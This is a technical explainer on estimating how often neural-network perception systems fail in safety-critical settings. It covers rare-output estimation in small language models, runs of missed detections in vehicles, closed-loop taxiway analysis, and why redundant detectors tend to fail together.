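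*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and Teh, 2018) applied multilevel splitting to neural networks. The method can handle larger networks than formal verification could at the time, and it estimates how common violations are. Finding no violation does not prove that none exist, because the result is only a statistical estimate.

### Rare outputs of language models

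To test such methods on trained networks, researchers need cases where they know the true probability. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety non-profit, created a set of these cases with small language models. A language model is also a classifier, because it reads a text and chooses the next token (a word or part of a word) from a fixed list, which here had 48,262 entries.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested estimation methods on models with one, two and four layers. They defined eight kinds of random text, such as strings of English words or hexadecimal characters, and ran each model on 4.3 billion samples of each kind. They then picked tokens that a model output between once in 100,000 times and once in a billion. Each method could use only about 65,000 runs of the model to estimate these probabilities, too few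 for most of the tokens to appear even once in plain sampling.

Two of the methods use importance sampling. One raises the probability of input tokens that make the target token more likely, treating each position in the text separately. The other takes a random walk through possible texts, changing one token at a time, so it can find combinations of tokens that have this effect together.

The other two methods extrapolate from the model's activations (its internal numbers) without looking for a text that produces the target. The simpler one fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score. The better one, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), splits the activations from each run into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, so 65,000 real runs yield 4.3 billion artificial ones.

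The table gives each method's average loss, where lower is better. The loss is larger for underestimates than for overestimates, so an estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, compared with 1.4 for one ten times too high.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
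| Importance sampling, whole texts | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling performed best, but even the best result for the largest model, a loss of 1.48, is poor by the standards of safety engineering. A method would get that loss if all its estimates were about 11 times too high, or if they were all nearly 4 times too low. Wu and Hilton also adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the known probabilities of other tokens, which an engineer who does not know any true probabilities could not do.

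QLD's weakness is that combining every first part with every second part is correct only if the two are independent. Multiplying two failure probabilities at an AND gate in a fault tree requires the same assumption. Wu and Hilton chose the parts so that they were uncorrelated, which does not guarantee independence. When they gave QLD many more samples, it improved for a while and then stopped, and it still performed worse than importance sampling.

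They remain interested in such methods because importance sampling has to find an input that causes the failure. Their example is a model that computes SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function. Finding an input that produces a particular output is practically impossible, but anyone can estimate its probability by treating the function as random.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison without the adjustment and added a new method, which applies multilevel splitting to the activations. Importance sampling looked much worse without the adjustment. For the rarest tokens, it often found no triggering text and gave an estimate of zero, which is an especially dangerous error in a safety estimate. QLD avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. The new method's estimates were closer to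 the truth on average but varied more.

Which method scores better depends on how heavily underestimates are penalized. When Parulekar and Liu compared the logarithms of the estimates, penalizing overestimates and underestimates equally, splitting scored better than QLD on all three models. When they penalized underestimates much more heavily, QLD scored better. A safety engineer would usually prefer the second way of scoring, but a method that happens to overestimate on this test does not provide an upper bound. Splitting is not safe either, because it samples from a simplified distribution fitted to the activations, and Parulekar and Liu traced some severe underestimates to a poor fit.

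### Estimates without any samples

In later work, ARC tried to avoid sampling altogether. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called cumulant propagation, which starts from a known distribution of inputs and calculates how each layer changes it. The method resembles interval arithmetic, but it passes on a summary of the whole distribution instead of a lowest and a highest value. The summary consists of the averages, the correlations between neurons and, for more accuracy, further terms that describe how the distribution differs from a bell curve.

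The method was tested on simple networks with random weights and 256 neurons per layer. With two hidden layers, its squared error was around 1,000 times smaller than that of plain sampling using the same number of arithmetic operations. With four hidden layers, the error was 10 to 100 times smaller, and with eight, the most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling.

The method did particularly well on rare events. Wu and colleagues estimated how often an output exceeds a high threshold in networks with four hidden layers, using about as much computation as 5,695 random samples. For probabilities around 1 in 570,000, the relative error was below 30%. By the formula above, plain sampling would need more than six million samples to match that accuracy.

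None of this yet applies to the train's classifier, because the method relies on random weights and training makes the weights non-random. Wu and colleagues have no accuracy guarantees for trained networks and expect that any method for them will need information about how training proceeded. Their method also requires a formula for the input distribution. It reduces the number of arithmetic operations, but in the current software some minor steps take up most of the running time.

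### Where the property and the inputs come from

Whether they prove, search or extrapolate, engineers have to supply two things that the network does not contain: a precise definition of failure and a probability for every input. If either is wrong, an exact calculation is as misleading as a test would be, as the invented detector shows:

| Assumption | Miss probability |
|---|---|
| All sizes are equally common | 22% |
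| Small objects are more common | 39% |
| Large objects are more common | 5% |
| All sizes are equally common, but objects smaller than 0.2 do not count as obstacles | 2.5% |

The contrast is evenly distributed in every row. In the second row, the frequency of each size falls steadily from twice the average at 0 to zero at 1, and in the third row it rises in the same way. All four figures are exact.

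For camera images, engineers have neither a formula for the distribution nor a definition of an obstacle in terms of pixels. One workaround is to put an image generator in front of the network. The competition reported by Ladner and colleagues includes a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft by camera. A second network generates the camera image from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. The combined network has only four inputs, so the competing tools can analyse it over whole ranges of positions. Nine tools solved all 60 problems, proving 59 and finding a counterexample for the other. As with simulated test images, the engineers know the right answer for every image, but the images may differ from real ones.

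Engineers can make up for a missing definition in a similar way. Wu and Hilton suggest that "the model writes buggy code" could become a precise property if a second language model judges the code. Even a perfect estimate of the probability of buggy code would then count code as correct whenever the judge fails to detect its bugs.

For the train, even a tiny omission by the image generator matters. If the generator never produces a kind of obstacle that makes up one in a million encounters, and the classifier always misses that kind, the calculation might prove a miss probability of zero even though the true probability is above the classifier's limit.

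## From errors per image to hazards per hour

Engineers need more than the error probability per image to calculate a hazard rate, even if they know that probability exactly. A camera that takes 10 images a second takes 36,000 an hour. If somebody is always in view and the detector misses them in 4% of the images, it makes 1,440 misses an hour. Most of these are harmless because the vehicle can still react to the next image, or because the person is not in its path. The harmful misses tend to occur in consecutive images, since whatever hides a person in one image is usually still there a tenth of a second later.

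The train calculation avoided this problem by assuming that the detector makes one decision about each obstacle. A real detector makes a new decision for every image, so engineers have to work out which sequences of misses are dangerous and how often they occur.

### Ten misses in a row

Suppose that the vehicle endangers a person only if the detector misses them in ten images in a row, which takes one second. (The figures are invented.) If the misses are independent, ten particular images are all misses with probability 0.04¹⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁴. A run can start at any image after a hit, so with somebody always in view the rate of dangerous runs is

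36,000 × 0.96 × 0.04¹⁰ ≈ 3.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour

or one in about 315,000 years.

Now suppose that misses persist, so that after one miss the next image is also a miss with probability r. If the overall miss rate is still 4%, a new run starts in a fraction 0.04 × (1 − r) of the images. Once it has started, it reaches ten misses with probability r⁹. Then:

dangerous runs per hour = 36,000 × 0.04 × (1 − r) × r⁹

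| Chance that another miss follows a miss | Average length of a run | Misses per hour | Runs of ten or more per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% (independent) | 1.04 images | 1,440 | 3.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 50% | 2 images | 1,440 | 1.4 |
| 90% | 10 images | 1,440 | 56 |

All three detectors get the same score on a test of separate images. Testers need video with the frames in order to tell them apart, because they have to count how often one miss follows another. Counting every miss as a hazard overstates the third detector's danger by a factor of 26. Assuming that misses are independent is much worse, because it understates the same detector's danger by a factor of about 150 billion.

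These rates also hold only if somebody is always in the vehicle's path. If somebody is there only 1% of the time, the rates fall about a hundredfold, and the third detector has a dangerous run roughly every two hours.

Differences between people can also produce runs of misses. In the extreme case, a detector finds 96% of people in every image of them and never finds the other 4%. Its miss rate is 4% both per image and per person. Engineers can use the per-image rate as a probability of failure per demand only in this case.

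### Tracking and filtering

Most vehicles combine several detections before acting. A tracker joins detections of the same object in successive images into a track, and fills gaps by extrapolating from earlier positions. A filter combines noisy measurements over time. The Kalman filter, for example, predicts where the object should be now and takes a weighted average of this prediction and the new measurement.

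Suppose a tracker keeps an object for nine images after the last detection. The vehicle in the example then becomes dangerous only after 19 misses in a row. The rate of dangerous runs falls from 1.4 an hour to one every 15 days for the second detector, but only from 56 to 22 an hour for the third. Tracking therefore handles short gaps in detection well but long ones poorly, and it does not help before an object is first detected.

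Filters also depend on how errors behave over time. Cima and colleagues treat the network as an imperfect sensor and list what a filter normally requires of a sensor's errors. The errors must average zero and have a known spread, but they do not have to follow a bell curve. The error in one image must also be uncorrelated with the errors in other images and with random disturbances in the object's motion.

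Correlation matters because a filter relies on errors cancelling out. Suppose each distance estimate is typically 2 metres off. If the errors are uncorrelated, the average of ten estimates is typically off by

2 ÷ √10 ≈ 0.63 metres

If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.9, the average is still off by about 1.9 metres. A filter that assumes no correlation would report an uncertainty of 0.63 metres in both cases, so the vehicle would leave too small a margin. If all the estimates are a metre too long, averaging does not remove that error.

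Tests of a network do not normally establish these properties. Cima and colleagues point out that a limit on the average size of the errors does not show that they average zero. They also distinguish two kinds of large error. One is an isolated mistake that may disappear if a single pixel changes, so the next image is no more likely than usual to be wrong. The other occurs where training data are scarce or the task is harder, and errors stay large for as long as the aircraft remains in those conditions. Developers should reduce the second kind with better training data and check each part of the input range separately.

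Daedalean, which wrote the report with EASA, develops avionics that use machine learning and has partnered with Honeywell and Avidyne to bring them to market. The report's main example is Daedalean's own system for spotting other aircraft, so the company has a commercial interest in showing that regulators can approve a network combined with a tracker. This interest gives little reason to doubt the list of requirements, which is standard filter theory and makes approval harder. But the public version omits the analysis of Daedalean's tracker because it is confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether the network's errors meet the requirements.

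### Which runs cause a collision

The limit of ten misses was an assumption. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) shows how engineers can derive such a limit from the vehicle's design. STEAM is an error model whose basic unit is a sequence of errors rather than a single error. MoSAFE is a method that finds the dangerous sequences by working backwards from the vehicle's behaviour to the detector.

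In the main example, a car travels at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) towards a stationary vehicle 117.5 metres ahead. It brakes gently and should stop 5 metres short. If the car no longer detects the vehicle, it stops braking and may accelerate. When it detects the vehicle again, it has to brake harder to make up for the lost time, at up to 8 metres per second squared.

According to simple equations of motion, interruptions to braking never cause a collision if they total less than 1.97 seconds. A collision in the worst of the four injury classes requires interruptions of more than 3.57 seconds. A single long interruption is more dangerous than several short ones. In one example, two interruptions totalling 4 seconds lead to an impact at 6 metres per second, but a single interruption of 2.39 seconds can cause an impact at the same speed.

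Next, Czarnecki and Kuwajima work back from the tracker to the detector. The tracker can bridge some of the detector's misses and never adds any, so the car loses no more braking time than the total time for which the detector misses the vehicle. At ten images a second, the manoeuvre spans at most 150 images, and if the detector misses the vehicle in fewer than 19 of them, its misses cannot cause a collision. This limit is deliberately cautious, because 19 scattered misses would usually do no harm.

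They then tested the method on a complete set of self-driving software in a detailed simulator. With values adjusted to that car, the model predicted that up to 16 misses in a row would be safe, including nine that the tracker bridges. The researchers made the detector miss the vehicle at the worst moment, 100 times for each length of run from 23 to 27 images. With 23 misses there were no collisions, with 24 there were collisions in 17% of the runs, and with 27 the car always crashed. The model's limit was lower mainly because it assumes that the car accelerates as hard as it can whenever it loses sight of the vehicle. (No collisions in 100 runs still leaves room for a collision probability of up to 3%.)

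Based on these results, engineers must limit the probability that the detector misses the vehicle in 24 or more of 56 successive images. For the 4% detectors in the earlier example, this probability is about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁹ per approach if the misses are independent and 1.7% if each miss has a 90% chance of being followed by another. At 1.7% per approach, a car that made ten such approaches an hour would have one with 24 or more misses about every six hours.

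Because this is a probability per approach, engineers can enter it in a fault tree as a basic event. Czarnecki and Kuwajima give an example in which dangerous braking results from either too many misses or a speed reading that is too low. They do not measure how often their detector produces a dangerous run, and leave this to tests under each set of road and weather conditions. The method also requires the detector to pass its results to the tracker in a form that people can interpret, so it does not work for a vehicle that consists mainly of neural networks exchanging unlabelled numbers.

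### From missed vehicles to collisions per hour

Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *MTBF Model for AVs*, start from the traffic instead. MTBF stands for mean time between failures, and here a failure is a collision. The researchers, from Intel and Mobileye, assume that a collision requires both a perception error and a dangerous traffic situation, and that the two are independent:

collisions per hour = perception errors per hour × share of time in a dangerous situation

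The estimate of the second factor comes from HighD, a collection of drone recordings of German motorways. A situation counts as dangerous if the vehicle in front is braking or the car behind could reach it within five seconds.

| Speed | Share of driving time | Share of that time in a dangerous situation |
|---|---|---|
| 80–100 km/h | 23.4% | 30.8% |
| 100–130 km/h | 64.0% | 17.6% |
| 130–180 km/h | 12.6% | 11.5% |

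Multiplying the two shares in each row and adding the products gives 19.9%. For one severe collision in a million hours, the limit on perception errors is therefore

10⁻⁶ ÷ 0.199 ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour

Oboril and colleagues summarise this as an error rate below 10⁻⁵, although a rate of exactly 10⁻⁵ would allow a collision about every 500,000 hours, half the target of a million hours. They calculate that human drivers on German motorways have a severe accident about every 130,000 hours, so the target is nearly eight times as long.

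The limit of 10⁻⁵ is per hour, not per image. A detector that processed ten images a second and made one error in 100,000 images would make an error every 2.8 hours and cause a collision about every 14 hours.

The limit also covers only severe errors. An error counts if it both changes the vehicle's decision about whether it is safe and could cause a collision with serious or fatal injuries. For a vehicle ahead, this means the real gap is shorter than the required safe distance but the perceived gap is longer. If the detector misses the vehicle ahead altogether, the perceived gap is infinite. The motorway calculation includes only these complete misses. It leaves out false alarms because in this traffic they would cause a serious rear-end collision only if they made the car brake hard for more than a second.

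This definition makes the independence assumption doubtful. If an error counts only when the real gap is too short, errors will tend to coincide with dangerous situations more than 19.9% of the time. In the worst case every error does, and the limit becomes 10⁻⁶ per hour, five times stricter.

The researchers also used the formula in the other direction. They ran PointPillars, a network that detects objects in lidar data, on 1.4 hours of recordings published by Lyft. They cautiously assumed that every missed vehicle was standing still and that the car was driving at the speed limit. They found three severe misses, which lasted 17 frames in total. They counted each frame as a separate error, which gives 12.1 errors an hour and a collision about every 25 minutes. If they had counted each miss as one error, the estimate would have been a collision about every 2.3 hours.

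Neither figure predicts how often a real car would crash, because there were only three events, the recordings do not come from motorways, and a commercial car would combine several sensors. The difference between the figures shows how much the estimate depends on how runs of missed frames are treated. Oboril and colleagues acknowledge that their error rate is the same for one miss of 500 frames as for 100 misses of five frames, although the danger is very different. They leave the duration of misses to future work.

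### Does the length of a miss matter?

*Modelling road hazards and the effect on AV safety of hazardous failures* (Popov, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) includes duration in a Markov model of a car moving between normal driving and dangerous traffic situations. Two of the researchers also worked on the MTBF model. When a dangerous situation begins, the car either recognises it or overlooks it. An overlooked situation can end harmlessly, lead to an accident, or be recognised late. The model also has a state for false alarms.

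In the HighD recordings at 100 to 130 km/h, a dangerous situation begins on average about 18 seconds after the last one ends, and lasts about four seconds. Over 9,100 hours, slightly more than a year of continuous driving, a car would meet roughly 1.5 million of them. The modeled accident probability is almost 2% if the car overlooks 1 in 10,000 of these situations, and about 8% if it overlooks 5 in 10,000.

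Popov and colleagues then varied the average time for which the car overlooks a situation from 0.8 to 3.2 seconds and found no visible effect on safety. Delays ten times longer had no visible effect either. They conclude that engineers do not need to estimate this time very precisely.

The model cannot support that conclusion, because it gives each overlooked situation a fixed probability of ending in an accident. In the basic case, this probability is 1 in 100,000 while the car overlooks the situation plus about 1 in 10,000 after the car recognises it late, or about 1 in 9,000 in total, whether the delay lasts a tenth of a second or half a minute. By contrast, in the simulations by Czarnecki and Kuwajima, four more missed images raised the share of collisions from zero to 100%. Duration would matter in the Markov model too if the accident probability rose with the delay.

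The three models count different things:

| | Oboril and colleagues | Popov and colleagues | Czarnecki and Kuwajima |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as an error | Each image with a severe miss | Each dangerous situation that the car overlooks at first | A pattern of misses during one manoeuvre |
| Effect of a longer miss | More errors | None on the accident probability | Decides whether the car crashes |
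| Chance that a dangerous error causes a collision | 100% | About 1 in 9,000 | From 0% for 23 misses to 100% for 27, at the worst moment |
| How often dangerous situations occur | From motorway recordings | From motorway recordings | Left to field data |

The two models use the same motorway recordings but different assumptions, 100% and 1 in 9,000. Engineers could replace these assumptions with results from simulations like those of Czarnecki and Kuwajima. Recordings would give the frequency of dangerous situations, video tests the probability of a miss of each duration, and the simulator the chance of a collision for each duration.

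The City and Intel model is still useful for showing how much safety depends on the rest of the vehicle. If just one in a million correctly recognised situations ends in an accident, the accident probability over 9,100 hours rises above 80%. At a miss rate of 1 in 10,000, the car recognises almost 10,000 times as many situations as it misses, so even a very small chance of responding badly to them can cause more accidents than all the misses.

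### Closed-loop analysis: an aircraft on a taxiway

All the calculations so far treat the traffic as given, but errors also change what happens next. If a network misestimates an aircraft's heading, the aircraft turns, and the next camera image shows the taxiway from a different angle. Engineers use closed-loop analysis to follow this cycle from the camera to the controls and back.

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) applied it to an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. A network called TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the line and its heading angle. A controller then steers left, right or straight on. The system fails if the aircraft gets more than 8 metres from the line or turns more than 35 degrees away from it.

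A complete model of the camera, the weather and a 24-layer network would be far too large to analyse. Păsăreanu and colleagues replace all of these with a table of error probabilities. They divide the aircraft's position into five bands and its heading into three, then count what TaxiNet reports for each true position and heading in 11,108 test images. The table for the heading is:

| True heading | Reported straight | Reported left | Reported right |
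|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

They combine the two tables with the controller's rules and a simple model of how the aircraft moves. The result is a Markov model that a probabilistic model checker can analyse regardless of the network's size. Călinescu and other team members had earlier used such tables in the DEEPDECS project to design controllers with safety guarantees.

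Suppose the aircraft starts on the centre line, heading straight. The controller should keep it straight, but does so only 61% of the time. It steers right 27% of the time and left 12% of the time. It steers right mainly because TaxiNet often reports a straight heading as left and the controller corrects for it.

The aircraft is now to the right of the line and heading right. TaxiNet is bad at recognising this heading, so there is a 19.9% chance that the controller drives straight on and the aircraft moves further right. From there, it drives straight on again with probability 17.2% and leaves the taxiway. The probability of this whole sequence is

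0.266 × 0.199 × 0.172 ≈ 0.9%

This sequence accounts for nearly all the risk of leaving the taxiway within three moves. The aircraft also has a 1.7% chance of turning too far. TaxiNet's overall accuracy, 70% for heading and 62% for position, does not show that the danger is almost entirely on the right.

Păsăreanu and colleagues also added a check that rejects an image when the network's internal values resemble those that accompanied large errors in earlier tests. It rejects 17.9% of images. After a rejection, the aircraft takes another image, but it stops trying after ten rejections in a row. The check lowers the chance of leaving the taxiway within three moves from 0.9% to 0.4%, and the chance of turning too far from 1.7% to 0.8%.

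The analysis accounts for errors that recur because a wrong turn can bring the aircraft into a position where TaxiNet performs worse. But it leaves out errors that recur because conditions persist between images, since the model draws an error from the table at every move, independently of the last one. If glare on the lens causes one misreading, it will probably cause the next. In the dangerous sequence, if the second mistaken decision to drive straight on always led to the third, the probability would rise from 0.9% to 5.3%. The check has the same problem. Ten rejections in a row have a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁸ if successive images are independent, but ten images of the same wet taxiway could easily all be rejected.

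The table also comes from a limited number of images. TaxiNet never reported a left heading as right in 2,101 images, and the model gives this error a probability of zero, although by the rule of three it could be up to 0.14%. The researchers calculated confidence intervals for the final results, but the program could analyse only the three-move version within two hours. Without the intervals, the model checker analysed a version ten times longer in less than a tenth of a second.

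The result is a probability for a given number of moves from a given starting position. To turn it into a hazard rate, engineers also need to know how long a move lasts and how often aircraft taxi. They would probably need narrower bands too, because in this model a single wrong turn carries the aircraft across a whole band.

### Separate tables for light and dark

A single table also mixes conditions in which the network performs very differently. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) found that TaxiNet estimates the heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones, so they make a separate table for each condition.

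Pooling bright and dark conditions in one error table can understate the probability of a run of errors. In a simplified example, suppose that an aircraft taxis half the time in bright light and half in the dark, and that errors are independent within each condition. With one pooled table, the error rate is 27.4%, and the probability of ten wrong headings in a row is 2.4 × 10⁻⁶. With a separate table for each condition, that probability is 2.2 × 10⁻⁴, about 90 times higher, and almost all of these runs occur in the dark.

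Watson and colleagues calculate a summary for each condition over a fixed number of moves. The summary gives the probability of failure from each starting state and the probability of ending in each of the other states. Engineers can then chain the summaries, for example to model an aircraft that passes from sunlight into shadow and back. If they don't know the order of conditions, the researchers' rules give an upper limit on the failure probability for any order. The same method works for a small racing car with lidar, using separate summaries for straight sections, left turns and right turns.

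The engineers still have to name the conditions and collect enough images of each. Within each condition, the model again treats errors on different images as independent. If TaxiNet fails on one particular patch of worn paint in the dark, the table for dark images averages those failures over the whole taxiway, and the calculated chance of a long run of errors will be too low.

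## Redundant classifiers, monitors and shared errors

The darkness that makes TaxiNet misjudge one image usually affects the next too. A second network looking at the same dark taxiway may make the same mistakes. This matters because engineers often deal with an unreliable component by adding another. If two detectors each miss 4% of obstacles and their misses are independent, both miss the same obstacle 0.16% of the time. Six such detectors would all miss an obstacle about four times in a billion, well below the train's limit of 1.2 in a million.

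Engineers can also add a monitor, which checks the classifier during operation and stops the train if something looks wrong. A monitor helps only with the misses it can recognise, so its value also depends on how often it fails at the same time as the classifier.

### A train with six detectors

Gleirscher and colleagues build their obstacle detector from two-channel modules, in which one channel uses a neural network and the other uses conventional image processing. Each channel has its own camera, processor board, power supply and wiring. The module's voter accepts a report from either channel, so the module misses an obstacle only if both channels miss it.

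The full system has three such modules, with differently trained networks and different image-processing software. A second voter brakes the train as soon as the three modules disagree. The system therefore overlooks an obstacle only if all six channels miss it.

To calculate how often this happens, the researchers need the miss probability of each channel and evidence that the channels fail independently. They propose a statistical test for each. They report no results from a real detector, so the 4% miss probability they use for each channel is an assumption.

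### Looking for obstacle types that a channel misses

The test for missed obstacles is based on the coupon collector's problem, the problem of working out how many packets a collector has to open to find every card in a series. With ten equally common cards, the average is 29 packets. If the series also has an eleventh card that appears in one packet in 1,000, the average rises to about 1,000.

The test uses groups of obstacle images instead of cards. For the network, two images belong to the same group if one can change gradually into the other while the network keeps reporting an obstacle. For the conventional software, images belong to the same group if they follow the same path through the program. Testers draw random obstacle images from a large database until they have at least one from every known group, and repeat this many times. If many images fit no group, the developers retrain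 the network.

Otherwise, the testers suppose that there is one more group of obstacles that the channel misses, and that each draw has some small probability of coming from it. They calculate how many draws would almost certainly include an image from this group. If that many draws include none, they conclude that the known groups are complete.

This method needs as many images as ordinary testing, although Gleirscher and colleagues propose it to avoid the large number that ordinary testing needs when the miss probability is small. An obstacle image that fits no group is a miss, so a series of draws without one is an ordinary error-free test. To have a 95% chance of finding a missed group that makes up 1 in 1,000 obstacles, testers need about 3,000 images, the same number that the rule of three gives. They will also never draw a type of obstacle that is absent from the database.

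The redundant design makes this step easier because each channel only has to achieve a modest miss rate. If a channel's true miss rate is 2%, a few hundred images are usually enough to show that it is no more than 4%.

### Testing for independence

To test independence, testers use another program to identify which pixels each channel relied on for each image. They then compare the two channels' pixels with a chi-squared test, a standard check for statistical dependence. If the test finds a dependence, developers retrain the network or change its structure. If it finds none, Gleirscher and colleagues conclude that the two channels miss obstacles independently, so they multiply the channels' miss probabilities.

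Two channels that rely on different features can still fail on the same inputs. One might recognise a lorry by its wheels and the other by its outline, and both might miss it in the dark. A test that compares the pixels they rely on can also give a false alarm, because two good channels will both use the pixels that show the lorry. A chi-squared test can also fail to detect a weak dependence.

Counting the obstacles that both channels miss would be more direct. If each channel misses 4% and the misses are independent, testers should find about 16 shared misses in 10,000 obstacles. If they find 50, the misses are clearly not independent. This test is practical for one module but not for the whole system. To support the claim that all six channels miss the same obstacle only 4.1 times in a billion encounters, testers would need more than 700 million encounters without such a miss.

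The researchers recognise bad weather as a shared cause. They expect at least one channel to detect dense fog because successive images look identical and contain no shapes, or to detect snow and sandstorms because the image turns into noise. The module then reports a fault and the train makes an emergency stop. Thin fog is more dangerous because it can hide a fallen tree in the distance while the nearby track still looks normal.

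### The hazard rate and the printed figures

Since the researchers' Markov model essentially multiplies the miss probabilities of a module's two channels, the results at two demands a day should be:

| Misses per channel | Misses per module, per demand | Misses per module, per hour | All three modules miss, per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.0004 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.3 × 10⁻¹² |
| 4% | 0.0016 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
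| 10% | 0.01 | 8.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 8.3 × 10⁻⁸ |

Some of the published figures differ from these. Gleirscher and colleagues give 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour for a module whose channels miss 4%, less than half the correct value. They also say that a module's miss probability ranges from 0.0016 to 0.005 when its channels miss between 2% and 10%, but multiplying the two channels' miss probabilities gives a range of 0.0004 to 0.01. Their final result of 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, about 300 times lower than the target of 10⁻⁷, is correct if the six channels are independent.

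The researchers also use the module failure rate to argue that the system need not detect triple faults. Their argument applies a rule from EN 50129, a European railway safety standard, and relies on each module failing less than 2 × 10⁻⁴ times per hour. Each module stays below that rate if the miss rate per channel is 4%, but not if it is 5%.

According to the table, the system would meet its target even if every channel missed one obstacle in ten. The calculation gives this result because it multiplies six probabilities as if the misses were independent.

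The design can also make the train brake unnecessarily. If each of the six channels independently raises a false alarm on 1% of clear images, at least one does so on 5.9% of them, and the train brakes. The calculation leaves out these false alarms because the model includes only obstacles and degraded images.

### Misses that all three modules share

Suppose that 5% of a module's misses have a cause that makes the other two modules miss the obstacle as well. Then all three miss it with a probability of at least

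0.05 × 0.0016 = 8 × 10⁻⁵ per demand

which gives

8 × 10⁻⁵ × (2/24) ≈ 6.7 × 10⁻⁶ per hour

This is 67 times the target and almost 20,000 times the rate for independent modules. Reliability engineers call the shared fraction the beta factor. It would have to be below about 0.075%, or one in 1,300 of a module's misses, to meet the target.

Only a very large test can verify such a small fraction. One in 1,300 of a module's misses is 1.2 misses per million obstacles, which is the limit for the whole detector. Testers who do not assume independence would therefore still need about 2.5 million encounters without a shared miss. Redundancy may make the train much safer without making the final figure easier to prove by testing.

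Gleirscher and colleagues point out that EN 50129 accepts redundancy only as protection against random hardware faults. The restriction makes sense, because a backup relay helps when identical relays wear out at different times, as they usually do, but a second copy of a network misses the same lorry as the first. The researchers conclude that railway standards alone cannot support certification of their design. They propose using ANSI/UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, which lets developers include failures from imperfect training in the analysis. However, that standard sets no numerical targets for the safety integrity levels, so developers would still have to take those from another source.

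### Why hard inputs make separate programs fail together

Different developers can work without any contact and still produce programs that fail on the same inputs. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained this by considering all the programs that different teams might write for the same task. Let θ(x) be the share of these programs that fail on input x. If we pick two programs at random, both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

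P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the result for independent failures. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, which is very unlikely for any real task.

Suppose, using invented figures, that one obstacle in 100 is hard to see, and each of the train's channels has a 50% chance of missing it. Each channel misses about 3.5% of the other obstacles, so its overall miss rate is still 4%. For any given obstacle, the channels fail independently.

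| Channels | All miss, if all obstacles are equally hard | All miss, if one obstacle in 100 is hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 4% |
| 2 | 0.16% | 0.37% |
| 6 | 0.0000004% | 0.016% |

With six channels and a few hard obstacles, the hazard rate is 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, or 130 times the target. Almost all joint misses involve hard obstacles, so removing errors on easy ones could considerably lower each channel's average error rate without making the train noticeably safer.

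Eckhardt and Lee calculated a similar example for programs that vote by majority and fail on average twice in 10,000 inputs. Five programs would be enough to bring the system's failure probability below 10⁻⁹ if they failed independently, but with the assumed variation in difficulty it takes 17. Extra programs can even make a majority vote worse, because if 60% of all possible programs fail on some input, a larger group is more likely to have a wrong majority. This problem doesn't affect the train, since a single detection is enough to stop the train, but every additional channel brings more false alarms.

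Eckhardt and Lee had no measurements of difficulty, so they invented their distributions. Knight and Leveson supplied measurements in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs, all from the same specification, to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment. In 1984, the researchers ran all 27 on a million further tests.

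Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of the tests. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same test about 126 times. This happened on 1,255 tests, including two on which eight programs failed.

The programmers made similar mistakes without copying from each other. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, for example, some programs calculated the angle at one of the points. The points are in line if that angle is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot the second case. Programs from both universities also shared failures, so having the same teacher does not explain them.

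Knight and Leveson do not conclude that redundancy is useless, and later research supports them. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, report clear evidence that several versions are more reliable than one, but no agreement on how much more reliable. The reliability of a particular system remains difficult to calculate. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* likewise notes that engineers can rarely estimate the variance in Eckhardt and Lee's formula.

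### Choosing detectors with different weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the programs come from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, considered versions that developers deliberately build by different methods. Each method then has its own difficulty for each input, θ₁ and θ₂, and the formula becomes

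P(both fail) = (average of θ₁) × (average of θ₂) + covariance of θ₁ and θ₂

The covariance is negative if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. Two versions can then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose that half of all encounters happen at night. An ordinary camera channel misses 1% of obstacles by day and 7% at night, while a thermal camera channel misses 7% by day, when the ground is warm, and 1% at night. (These figures are also invented.) Each channel misses 4% overall. Two ordinary camera channels would both miss the same obstacle in 0.25% of encounters, compared with 0.16% for two independent channels and 0.07% for an ordinary camera paired with a thermal one.

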